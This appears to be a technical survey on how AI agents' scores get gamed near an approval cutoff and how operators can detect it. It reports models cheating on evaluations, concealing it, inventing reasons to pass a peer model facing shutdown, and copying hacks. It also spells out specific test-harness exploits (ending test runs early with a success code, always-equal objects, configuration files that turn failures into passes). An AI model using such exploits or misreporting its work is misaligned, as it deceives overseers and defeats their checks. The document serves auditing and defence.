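In best-of-$n$ selection, the agent produces $n$ attempts, the evaluator scores them all, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. This is a standard way to get better results from a language model. The operator usually sets it up, and it involves no intent to mislead.

In 2022 OpenAI published an analysis of best-of-$n$ as a clean setting for studying Goodhart's law. It needed a measure of how hard a given method pushes on the score, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from what the model would produce without it. For best-of-$n$ this is

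$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

in units called nats. The best of 4 attempts has a divergence of 0.64 nats and the best of 64 has 3.2. Because it grows only with the logarithm of $n$, reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 attempts. Ten nats was roughly where OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by reward) began to lower true quality in tasks such as summarisation. The same measure covers retrying until something passes, where it equals minus the logarithm of the chance of passing, or 1.84 nats in the example with true quality at 70.

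The KL divergence measures the amount of selection, but the same amount can produce real improvement or none. If all twenty attempts have a true quality of 70 and their scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 10, the highest score averages 89 even though the work is no better. If true quality also varies around 70 with the same standard deviation, the highest score averages about 96 and the true quality of that attempt averages about 83, so half of the increase is real. The rest is a winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high.

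Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) later studied when true quality stops rising. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, they proved that under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold, and they give an algorithm for finding it from examples whose true quality is known. The theorem also allows true quality to keep rising, so they overstate it when they say it shows that reward hacking is inevitable.

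Iyengar adds that as $n$ grows, the accuracy of the chosen answer approaches that of answers in the highest band of scores. An operator considering best-of-100 should therefore check the accuracy of the top-scoring answers, which an average over everything above the cutoff can hide. A model may also produce a good answer far more often than the selection method picks one. On one set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N by how often its choice wins a head-to-head comparison. They find it still open to reward hacking and propose a variant that provably removes the problem in that setting.

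Best-of-$n$ doesn't necessarily make scores pile up at the cutoff, because the cutoff plays no part in which attempt is chosen. In the example with identical attempts, 2.3% of the chosen scores lie between 78 and 80 and 5.5% between 80 and 82, but this increase is part of a smooth rise towards the high 80s. Reviewers can look for the discarded attempts, if anyone kept them, and for a drop in score when an independent evaluator scores the chosen work.

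### Moving effort to what the evaluator measures

An agent with limited time can raise its score by taking time from the parts of the work the evaluator doesn't see. Suppose true quality is the average of two parts, both at 70, and the evaluator sees only one. If the agent raises that part to 80 and lets the other fall to 55, the score rises by 10 and true quality drops to 67.5. The agent may never have thought about the unseen part, and a team that keeps whichever instructions score best can cause this shift without noticing.

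*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, describes a task in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were right. Some trained models stopped inferring rules and listed labels instead, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker still scored the labels correctly, but the score no longer had much to do with finding rules.

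Stroebl and colleagues offer weaker evidence from programming. Programs that passed limited tests but failed fuller ones were also worse than correct programs on comments, line length and naming, which no test measured. The models weren't sacrificing one quality to improve another, so this shows only that unmeasured faults tend to occur together.

When an agent games a score, the quality gap between the parts of the work that the score measures and the parts it doesn't widens. Reviewers can see this gap only if they check the unmeasured parts. Scores cluster at the approval threshold only if the agent also stops raising its score once it gets there.

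### Exploiting a flaw in the evaluator

An evaluator can also misjudge what it is supposed to measure, but this lets bad work through the gate only when it accepts work it should reject. Gupta and Joshi report that when programs that compare an answer with a reference make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Test suites err more often by accepting incorrect work, because no suite covers everything. In one study Gupta and Joshi survey, a deliberate search found a known-bad repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Judge models also tend to be lenient, though not always. *OSReward* (2026) found that about two-thirds of the mistakes made by AI judges watching agents operate a computer consisted of accepting an unfinished task as done.

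Some agents go further and interfere with the evaluation itself, or look up the answer. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested on its cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to reach the goal by out-of-scope or forbidden means, without being prompted to. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because AISI counts only attempts that an AI monitor caught.

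AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying deceptive intent. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 post by Hamin and Edelman for NIST, the American standards institute, likewise counts any solution the evaluator didn't intend as cheating, regardless of what the agent understood.

The record of the agent's actions and the approved work are better places to look than the agent's own account. Approved pieces of work may share an odd feature unrelated to the task. Asking the agent is less reliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Often their written reasoning didn't mention it. Rescoring with the same evaluator won't help, because the same flaw will produce the same high score.

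### How pass/fail training produces the same pattern

Many language models are trained using an approval rule. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes passing answers more likely. A wrong answer that the program accepts gets the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are errors that the checker accepts and 50% fail. Training that favours whatever passes could end with 80% correct answers and 20% accepted errors. The pass rate would double to 100%, but the share of accepted errors would also double. This can happen without the model knowing that an answer is wrong or planning to hide it.

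Here errors make up a fifth of accepted answers before and after training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when that share, $q$, grows. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions of change in the model's parameters that most increase the probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers respectively. In their idealised model, with a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer, $q$ grows exactly when

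$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The term with $q$ is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The other term can be positive or negative. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers, as might happen if both came with more confident wording. When this term is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks.

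Errors that work on many questions are the most likely to spread. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that reward hacking increased when the same error worked on more questions, and that this effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. With a single shared model, an error that earns reward on one question carries over to others. The size of the training steps also affected whether training amplified or suppressed the errors.

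An agent can take advantage of random scoring errors by retrying, but a model has a much harder time learning to exploit them in training, because nothing in the answer predicts them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% without the reversals. Training does take advantage of predictable errors. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature that the model could easily produce, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

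Training can nevertheless produce exactly the same distribution of scores as retrying. Suppose a model's outputs score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and the differences come from features that the evaluator rewards. If training only shifts the model towards its own passing outputs, the new scores average 85, with 27% between 80 and 82. Unlike with retries, the log contains only one attempt per item. The gain is real if those features are real improvements.

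Two experiments compared the score used in training with a better one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a small model against deliberately lenient checkers while an exact checker scored every answer in the background. In every repetition, training on the main lenient checker produced a lower true score than training on the exact one, though the difference was not always statistically significant. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak evaluator's scores rose sharply during training, while those of a reference panel rose much less and levelled off. When training used a stronger evaluator, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time at the start, its scores stayed close to the panel's.

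Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect any of this from the training record alone. The checker returns 1 for every answer it accepts, so the record would look the same whether all of those answers were correct or some were wrong. The proof assumes that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the checker's verdict. An operator who opens a file marked as a pass and finds a blank page does know more, because they have in effect carried out an audit.

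### Evaluators who lift near misses

Sometimes the evaluator raises the score without the agent doing anything. An evaluator who sees that an item scored 79, just short of passing, and knows the consequences of failing may add a point, as teachers did in New York's school exams.

AI judges can lean the same way. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three judge models whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe, and varied only a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. The largest shift was on borderline responses, where one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. This happened when the sentence promised wide release for high scores, which ought to make a judge stricter. That judge's written reasoning didn't mention the consequences in any of its 4,560 judgments. Of the 72 combinations of judge, test and wording, 58 showed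 more leniency or no change, but including those with no change overstates how consistent the effect was.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study, a model graded another model that would be shut down if it scored below a threshold. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers correct, and reasoned that this would help the other model pass. This was intentional in the ordinary sense, whereas the judges who graded borderline cases more leniently may not have had that aim. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency in five models. The tendency was about as strong when a human employee's job was at stake, so loyalty among AI systems is a poor explanation. Both studies used invented companies and stated the stakes explicitly, and an evaluator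 that isn't told the cutoff or the consequences has less reason to inflate a score.

Raising near misses over the cutoff changes only the scores close to it. If evaluators raised every item between 78 and 80 in the single-attempt example to just over 80, that range would lose all 532 of its items and the count above it would rise from 436 to 968. Scores below 78 would stay the same, whereas retrying empties the whole range below the cutoff. The effect should also differ between evaluators, and any surviving earlier drafts of the scores will show the changes.

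| Route | Who acts | Is intent needed? | Trace in the scores | Trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the cutoff | Agent | No | Pile just above the cutoff | Run ends soon after the first passing check |
| Retrying until a pass | Agent or a resubmission script | No | Cliff at the cutoff if only last scores survive, otherwise none | Many attempts per item; unchanged work scores lower when rescored |
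| Best of many attempts | Agent or operator | No | General rise, usually with no jump at the cutoff | Discarded attempts; lower scores from an independent evaluator |
| Moving effort to measured qualities | Agent or the team tuning it | No | Measured parts rise; no pile unless the agent stops at the cutoff | Unmeasured parts get worse |
| Exploiting an evaluator's flaw | Agent | No, though some agents know the rules forbid it | High scores that persist when the same evaluator rescores | Forbidden actions in the run record; odd features shared by approved work |
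| Training on pass/fail rewards | Training process | No | Pass rate rises; possible pile above the cutoff with one attempt per item | None in the training record; an audit finds accepted errors |
| Lifting near misses | Evaluator | No, though some evaluators do it deliberately | Gap just below the cutoff and excess just above, with other scores unchanged | Revised scores; differences between evaluators |

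## Judging whether gaming will spread among many agents

Most of several hundred agents can come to score 80 or more without colluding. Each agent may respond to the cutoff on its own, because all of them face the same incentive. Agents may also copy work that they have seen pass. The system may send more work to the agents that pass most often, so gaming grows even if no agent changes its behavior. And if the operator can approve only a fixed number of outputs, inflation by some agents raises the score that the rest need. These processes can happen together, but they call for different remedies.

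### Agents that respond separately to the same rule

Agents that face the same benefit, effort and risk will tend to make the same choice about whether to inflate their scores. This applies strongly to a thousand copies of one model, because they have nearly everything in common.

Models also game when tested one at a time. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and had a program record every use of them. Across twelve models, the share of runs in which a model used a flaw, averaged over four kinds of flaw, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a further test of five models, the rate rose with game difficulty for most models and games. So if an operator gives a group of agents harder work in the same week, they may all start gaming then, and it will look as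 if the gaming spread from one agent to another.

The wording of a rule can have a similar effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Correct code always failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy it. Among agents that had seen nobody else's work, 30 of 68 broke the rule when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. (The agents without the sentence worked under team instructions and the others worked alone, so the comparison is slightly uneven.)

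### Developers who train for what the evaluator covers

Companies that build AI models also face a common incentive when they all compete on the same published tests. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each task $f$ in a large set has a weight $\mu(f)$ for how much it matters to society, and the evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score models, and the developer then builds the model it expects to score best. Society's benefit is the model's average performance over all the tasks, weighted by $\mu$, including those that nobody tested.

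If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out some tasks, the developer has no reason to work on the missing ones. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list, there is some set of tasks and weights for which the model that is best for the developer is worse for society than another it could have built. Some published tests may still do no harm, since skill at the listed tasks may carry over to the others.

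Their alternative is to test one task, drawn at random from a private list. The developer must then guess what might come up, and its best choice is to do well on average over everything it thinks possible. If $\tilde\pi$ describes those beliefs, the loss to society is at most

$$4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi),$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the beliefs match the true weights and 1 when they have nothing in common. A well-informed developer that credits the evaluator with knowing as much as it does will therefore train for tasks the evaluator has never heard of. The guarantee is loose, however. The loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the bound is of no use once the distance passes 0.25.

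Keeping the task list secret also becomes less effective over time. Evaluators prefer to use several tasks because a single task gives a noisy score, but each round of testing reveals more of the list. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, and an evaluator that covered four of the eight underlying skills. The loss grew from round to round when the evaluator kept drawing from the same narrow list, and it grew faster when each round used more tasks. When the evaluator instead kept adding the kinds of task it had neglected, the loss rose at first and then fell.

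The model contains only one developer, and its results depend on beliefs that are hard to measure. But ten developers would have the same incentive as one, and all ten could neglect the same tasks without coordinating. Their scores on the published tasks would be genuine, while their work on untested tasks would suffer, as it does when a single agent shifts its effort to whatever the evaluator measures.

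A shared test need not make developers alike, though. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) present a theoretical model in which developers invest in several capabilities to beat their rivals. Developers who turn investment into capability in similar ways end up with similar LLMs, but those with different strengths can remain different. Raman and colleagues also examined data from LM Arena, which ranks LLMs by people's votes between pairs of answers, and OpenRouter, which gives access to many LLMs. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept some of their own strengths, and the top of the ranking became more crowded. When many LLMs score just above the same threshold, ordinary catching up may therefore be the cause. This doesn't contradict Truong and colleagues, because Raman and colleagues studied only categories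 that the rankings measure.

### Copying work that has passed

Vaid's experiments distinguish copying from independent responses to a shared incentive better than most, because they changed only what an agent could see of its teammates' work. All the agents in one experiment knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% cheated when the team's record showed no cheating, and 96% cheated when it showed one accepted cheat. The shared incentive therefore accounts for 44 percentage points and the example for another 52. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%, so nearly all of its cheating came from the example. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

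In one test, rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from learning them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round. Over three further rounds on the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the next problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the problem.

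Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, traced how gaming spread from agents that had learned it in training to agents that had not. Their evaluator was a standard Python testing tool that runs the submitted code and also loads any extra files that come with it. Because of this flaw, a submission can pass without solving the problem by ending the test run early with a success code, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, or including a configuration file that turns failed results into passes.

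Hu and colleagues first trained four small open-weight models on invented documents that described these tricks and called them misaligned. They then trained the models on hard programming problems, rewarding them for passing the flawed evaluator. The instructions at this stage didn't mention the tricks, but all four models came to use them. Two models became source agents. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly used the configuration file, and the other, based on Gemma 3 12B, mostly ended the tests early.

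The target agents ran on fourteen models without this training. Before attempting each of 163 problems, a target read three, five or ten of a source agent's passing solutions to other problems. Hu and colleagues counted a result as a confirmed hack only if the code contained a known trick, passed the flawed evaluator and failed a stricter one. They then tried other forms of contact: feedback after a failed attempt, a shared memory of past submissions and results, and a written plan from the source agent. These are the percentages of confirmed hacks for six of the targets, with the Qwen model as the source:

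| Target | After reading ten solutions | After failing and receiving feedback | With a shared memory | Following a plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 16.0 |

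The columns are measured differently, so they don't fairly rank the forms of contact. The feedback column, for instance, covers only problems where the first attempt failed, and counts a problem if any later attempt was a hack. Most of Claude Opus 4.7's first attempts were hacks that passed, so it rarely failed at first and its figure in that column is very uncertain.

Even so, a model that rarely picks up tricks through one form of contact may pick them up through another. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a trick on its first attempt, but used one on about a quarter of the problems it had failed and had to retry. Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever copied the configuration trick from code, but quite often followed plans that called for it. When the planner could revise its plan after each failure, the rate rose to 40.9%. An operator who tests only first attempts, or only shared code, could easily conclude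 wrongly that a population is safe.

The form of the trick also affected how often models copied it. Claude Opus 4.7 copied less than 20% of the time from the Gemma source, whose tricks mostly ended the tests early. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like reusable test equipment, whereas a bare command to quit has no obvious connection with the problem. A low copying rate can also mean that a model couldn't work out how to use a trick, so it isn't always a sign of good behaviour.

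The controls suggest that the gaming came from the source agents. When sources were trained only on the documents or only by reward, at most 2.1% of the targets' submissions contained confirmed hacks. A planner with neither kind of training led to hacks on at most 1% of problems.

Vaid's results conflict with those of Hu and colleagues on which company's models best resist copying. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 copied far less than Claude Opus 4.7 did, while in Vaid's tests the OpenAI models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't. The two studies used different models, tricks and instructions, so an operator can't safely apply either study's rates to another system.

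### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the hacks would persist after the source agent was removed. In each chain, one clean agent read the source's passing work, a second read the first one's passing work, and so on through six agents. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On problems that the target model solved at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains.

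A short calculation explains the difference. Let $x$ be the share of hacks among the passing submissions that agents can read, and suppose that each agent reads $k$ of them. When $x$ is small, the chance that one of the $k$ is a hack is about $kx$. Let $\theta$ be the probability that an agent produces a hack after reading exactly one, and let $u$ be the probability that its submission passes when it has read none. Out of every attempt, about $kx\theta$ is then a passing hack and about $u$ is a passing submission of any kind. The share of hacks among the next agent's passing work is the ratio of the two:

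$$x_{\text{next}} \approx R\,x, \qquad R=\frac{k\theta}{u}.$$

The propagation factor $R$ works like the reproduction number of an infection. A small share of hacks grows if $R$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose agents read five submissions and copy a single hack 5% of the time, so $k\theta$ is 0.25. If honest attempts succeed half the time, $R$ is 0.5 and each round halves the share of hacks. If the work gets harder and honest success falls to 0.2, $R$ is 1.25 and the share doubles about every three rounds. The hacks spread because agents produce fewer honest solutions to compete with them, even though the agents are no more willing to copy than before.

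The tipping point in this example is an honest success rate of 0.25, so a fall from 0.26 to 0.24 is enough to make gaming spread instead of decline. Gaming would spread slowly at first, taking about 17 rounds to double, which gives an operator who tracks $u$ some time to react.

The theorem assumes that agents draw their reading at random, independently and with replacement, from the previous agent's passing work, and that their responses depend only on how many hacks they have read. It also assumes that the tasks, the evaluator and the kinds of hack stay the same, that honest attempts sometimes pass, and that no agent hacks without an example. The result concerns expected shares, so in a small group chance may end the spread even when $R$ is above 1. It applies only while hacks are rare, so a large enough batch of hacks could still grow with $R$ below 1, because agents that read several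 may be much more likely to copy them.

The assumption that nobody hacks without an example held in the attempts Hu and colleagues used for their estimates, but it clearly fails in Vaid's experiments. If agents sometimes start gaming on their own, gaming never dies out, and copying multiplies it. For example, if 2% of passing work would be hacks without copying and $R$ is 0.5, the share settles at roughly 4%.

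Hu and colleagues compared the formula with their chains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, they estimated $R$ at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked code included comments justifying the trick, and below 1 when it did not. The chains grew as the comments became more common and more persuasive. The trick had also become much easier to pass on by the sixth agent. Qwen3-235B copied it 87.1% of the time after reading ten of that agent's solutions, compared with 15.6% for solutions from the original Gemma source. The theorem assumes that $\theta$ is fixed, but it rose as the trick spread, so an estimate made early in an outbreak may be too low.

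They also added known honest solutions to the pool that agents read from. The formula predicted that the hacks would stop growing once these solutions made up about 53% of the candidate submissions. The hacks grew when no solutions were added, persisted at 36%, and died away at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that dilution works as the formula describes, though it comes from one model and three chains at each level.

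Removing the agents that started the spread may not reverse it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), 50 agents repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing what the others had chosen. On one question, adding 35 agents that never changed their minds moved the group to a new opinion, and the group kept it after those agents were removed. On another question, even 225 such agents produced only a temporary change. The agents in this study were stating opinions and had no score to gain, but an operator who suspends the first offenders should still check what the others do afterwards.

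### Sending more work to agents that pass

Many systems assign work according to past results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest agents pass 50% of the time and gaming agents 90%, and that each round the system divides the work in proportion to the previous round's passes. The ratio of gaming agents' work to honest agents' work then grows by a factor of 1.8 each round. If gaming agents start with 10% of the work, they have about 68% after five rounds. The overall pass rate rises from 54% to 77%, so this way of assigning work appears to be succeeding.

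Hu and colleagues tested whether AI orchestrators, models that assign tasks to other agents, favor agents that game an evaluator. For each task, the orchestrator chose among four coders: a source agent that gamed the flawed evaluator and three clean agents. It saw each coder's size, cost, earlier submissions and pass rate under that evaluator, and was told to get tasks solved correctly at low cost. In a control, a clean counterpart replaced the source agent under the same name, size and price. Several orchestrators chose the gaming agent more often than its clean counterpart, and the preference also appeared without the information about size and cost. The orchestrators didn't game anything themselves, but their choices could also increase copying, since a source agent that gets more tasks puts more of its code where other agents will read it.

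In a related test, a model combined four agents' solutions into one final answer. When the source agent was Gemma and only its solution had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a confirmed hack in 42.7% of cases. When a clean agent's solution had also passed, the rate was below 1% for every model tested. In the chains, too, the outcome depended on whether honest passing work was available.

Selection can change a population of agents even when none of them knows the selection rule. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran groups of twenty agents on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents used the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each earned a fixed payment for any answer, right or wrong, and paid for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a varied copy of a successful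 agent's instructions replaced it. Average accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because agents that showed less working spent less and survived.

The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how payment worked, so strategy can't explain the fall in accuracy. The copying process can't explain it either, because accuracy did not fall, and may have risen, in a control group that had no payments and replaced agents at random. This market had no approval cutoff and the pressure was on cost, but an operator who retires agents with low pass rates and clones those with high ones is running much the same process.

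### Competing for a limited number of places

Some systems approve a fixed number of outputs instead of everything above a fixed score. The cutoff is then the lowest approved score, as in the earlier contest where only the two most confident agents were selected. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) studies this using the example of college admissions. Applicants know last year's cutoff and work to beat it, which changes this year's. The cutoff may swing from year to year at first, but under certain conditions it settles at an equilibrium, where applicants' responses to the cutoff produce the same cutoff again.

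Suppose the honest scores of 10,000 outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, only 2,000 outputs can be approved, and agents are willing to inflate a score by up to 10 points to get approval. With honest scores, the cutoff would be 80. If it stayed there, agents whose outputs deserved between 70 and 80 would inflate their scores to 80, and 3,000 outputs would qualify for 2,000 places. The cutoff therefore settles at 90, which agents will inflate a score to reach only if the honest score is at least 80. The same 2,000 outputs are approved, but half of them now have inflated scores.

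*Strategic Ranking* (2021) proves that effort leaves the order of applicants unchanged in this way under a wide range of rewards. Sahoo and Wager point out that the result requires everyone to be equally able to raise their score. If only half the agents in the example can inflate, the cutoff settles at 85. About 250 honest outputs with scores between 80 and 85 then lose their places to inflated ones that would otherwise have scored between 75 and 80. An agent that never wanted to game must now either game or do better work to keep its place.

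Competition may also make agents more willing to exaggerate. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that language models in a debate became much more boastful and aggressive when their instructions stressed competition, and were hardly so otherwise. But Roth and colleagues found that higher stakes had little effect on how often models exploited planted flaws, and the Claude and Gemini models did so less when the instructions threatened to replace them. The difference may be because boasting takes much less effort than finding and using a flaw.

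### Telling the four apart in population data

An operator can't use the overall approval rate to tell these processes apart. For each output, the operator needs a record of which agent produced it, when, on what kind of task, what other agents' work that agent had read, how it got the task, and what cutoff applied.

Routing is the easiest to measure. Let $w_i$ be agent $i$'s share of all the work and $g_i$ the share of its output that an audit finds to be gamed. Between two periods, the change in the overall rate of gaming is

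$$\Delta G=\sum_i \Delta w_i\,g_i+\sum_i w_i'\,\Delta g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the earlier rate and $w_i'$ the later share of the work. The first sum is the effect of moving work between agents, and the second is the effect of agents changing their behaviour. Suppose two agents with gaming rates of 2% and 20% each do half the work. Later the worse agent does 80% of it and its rate has crept up to 21%. Overall gaming has risen from 11% to 17.2%, and 5.4 of those 6.2 points come from routing. Retraining the agents would miss most of the problem.

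Copying is harder to establish because agents that read each other's work often share the same tasks, and Roth and colleagues' results show that harder tasks alone can raise gaming. The operator should therefore compare agents that did similar work at the same time but differed in what they had read. Even then, reading others' work can lead agents to cheat without copying. Among Vaid's agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, though they had seen no cheat to copy. None of the agents with an empty record cheated.

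A shared oddity, such as the same unnecessary file, suggests copying if the agents run on different models, but agents on the same model may well find the same trick independently. A lack of shared code is weak evidence that the trick didn't spread, since every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own version. The most reliable check is to choose at random which past submissions each agent can read, then see whether those given gamed submissions are more likely to game the score themselves.

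| Process | What the records should show | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate responses | Agents without contact start gaming after the same change in rules or difficulty | Gaming continues when agents can't see each other's work |
| Copying | Gaming follows exposure to gamed work, on similar tasks | Gaming is higher among agents randomly given gamed work to read |
| Routing | Each agent's rate stays steady while work moves to those with high rates | Overall gaming falls when the operator assigns work at random |
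| Competition for places | The cutoff rises while the number approved stays the same | Inflation slows when the same agents face a fixed cutoff |

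## Testing the scores for a pile-up at the cutoff

If nobody is aiming for the cutoff of 80, the number of items at each score should change only gradually around it. An operator can use the approval log alone to check for bunching, which is an excess of items just above the cutoff and a shortage just below it.

Economists developed most of these tests to check regression discontinuity studies. Such a study might measure the effect of a scholarship by comparing students who just qualified with students who just missed out. The comparison works only if students can't choose which side of the cutoff they land on, so researchers check whether the number of students jumps there. They usually hope to find no jump, whereas an auditor needs to know whether there is one.

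### Preparing the scores

The record should include every attempt, even failures and withdrawals, with the agent, the time and the cutoff in force at the time. A log that keeps only each item's last score can show a sudden jump in the number of scores at 80 when the full log shows none, as in the retrying example. It therefore helps to test first attempts and final scores separately. If the cutoff changed from 80 to 85 during the period, the operator should subtract the cutoff in force from each score before pooling the scores. The operator should also check whether the system rounds scores before comparing them with the cutoff. If it rounds 79.6 up to 80, a cutoff of 80 is really 79.5.

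The next step is to plot the number of items at each score. Wide bars can hide a pile-up, and a bar from 78 to 82 may hide it completely because it combines the shortage just below the cutoff with the excess at or just above it.

Before testing, the operator decides how far to look on either side of the cutoff. The operator should base this window on something other than the scores under test, such as an earlier month's data or the number of points that a known trick adds. An analyst who tries many windows and keeps the most striking result will eventually find a jump even in scores that nobody has gamed. The operator then tests for a jump within the chosen window and, if there is one, estimates how many items moved.

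### Comparing neighbouring scores

The simplest test treats each item near the cutoff as a coin toss. If the window around the cutoff is narrow enough, an item whose score wasn't gamed is about as likely to land on one side as the other, and the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of any split. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) gives the example of 53 items out of 100 on one side. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 62% of the time, so this split is not evidence of gaming.

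In the illustrative system, suppose 150 items score 79 and 250 score 80. Out of 400 items, a fair coin would put about 200 at 80, with a standard deviation of 10. The observed count is therefore five standard deviations too high:

$$z=\frac{250-200}{\sqrt{400\times 0.5\times 0.5}}=5.$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million times.

According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), this test suits both whole-number and continuous scores, and its probabilities are exact even in small samples, provided that the window is fixed and the assumed odds are right. The assumed odds can be wrong even when nobody has gamed the scores. In the earlier example of single attempts with an average score of 70, 532 items scored between 78 and 80 and 436 between 80 and 82, because fewer items score that far above the average. The binomial test gives $z=-3.1$ even without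 gaming. If agents then lifted 48 items over the cutoff, there would be 484 on each side and the test would not detect the gaming. It is therefore worth repeating the test in several windows, each inside the last, and giving more weight to the results from the narrower ones.

The test also assumes the scores are independent. If the 400 items came in batches of ten near-identical outputs from copies of one agent, they would carry about as much information as 40 separate items, and $z$ would fall to 1.6.

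### Whole-number scores

With whole-number scores, the window can't be narrower than one score on each side, so the slope of the distribution is harder to avoid. *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections* (Frandsen, 2017) proposed a test that compares the count at the cutoff with the counts on both sides of it. On a straight slope, the middle of three neighbouring counts equals the average of the other two, so about a third of the items at 79, 80 and 81 should score 80, however steep the slope is.

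Real distributions curve a little. Frandsen's program, *R/rddisttest.R*, lets the analyst set a number $K$, which is the largest proportion by which the honest count at the cutoff could differ from the average of its neighbours. The honest share can then lie anywhere from

$$\frac{1-K}{3-K}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{1+K}{3+K},$$

and the program reports a jump only when the observed share lies too far outside this range for chance to explain.

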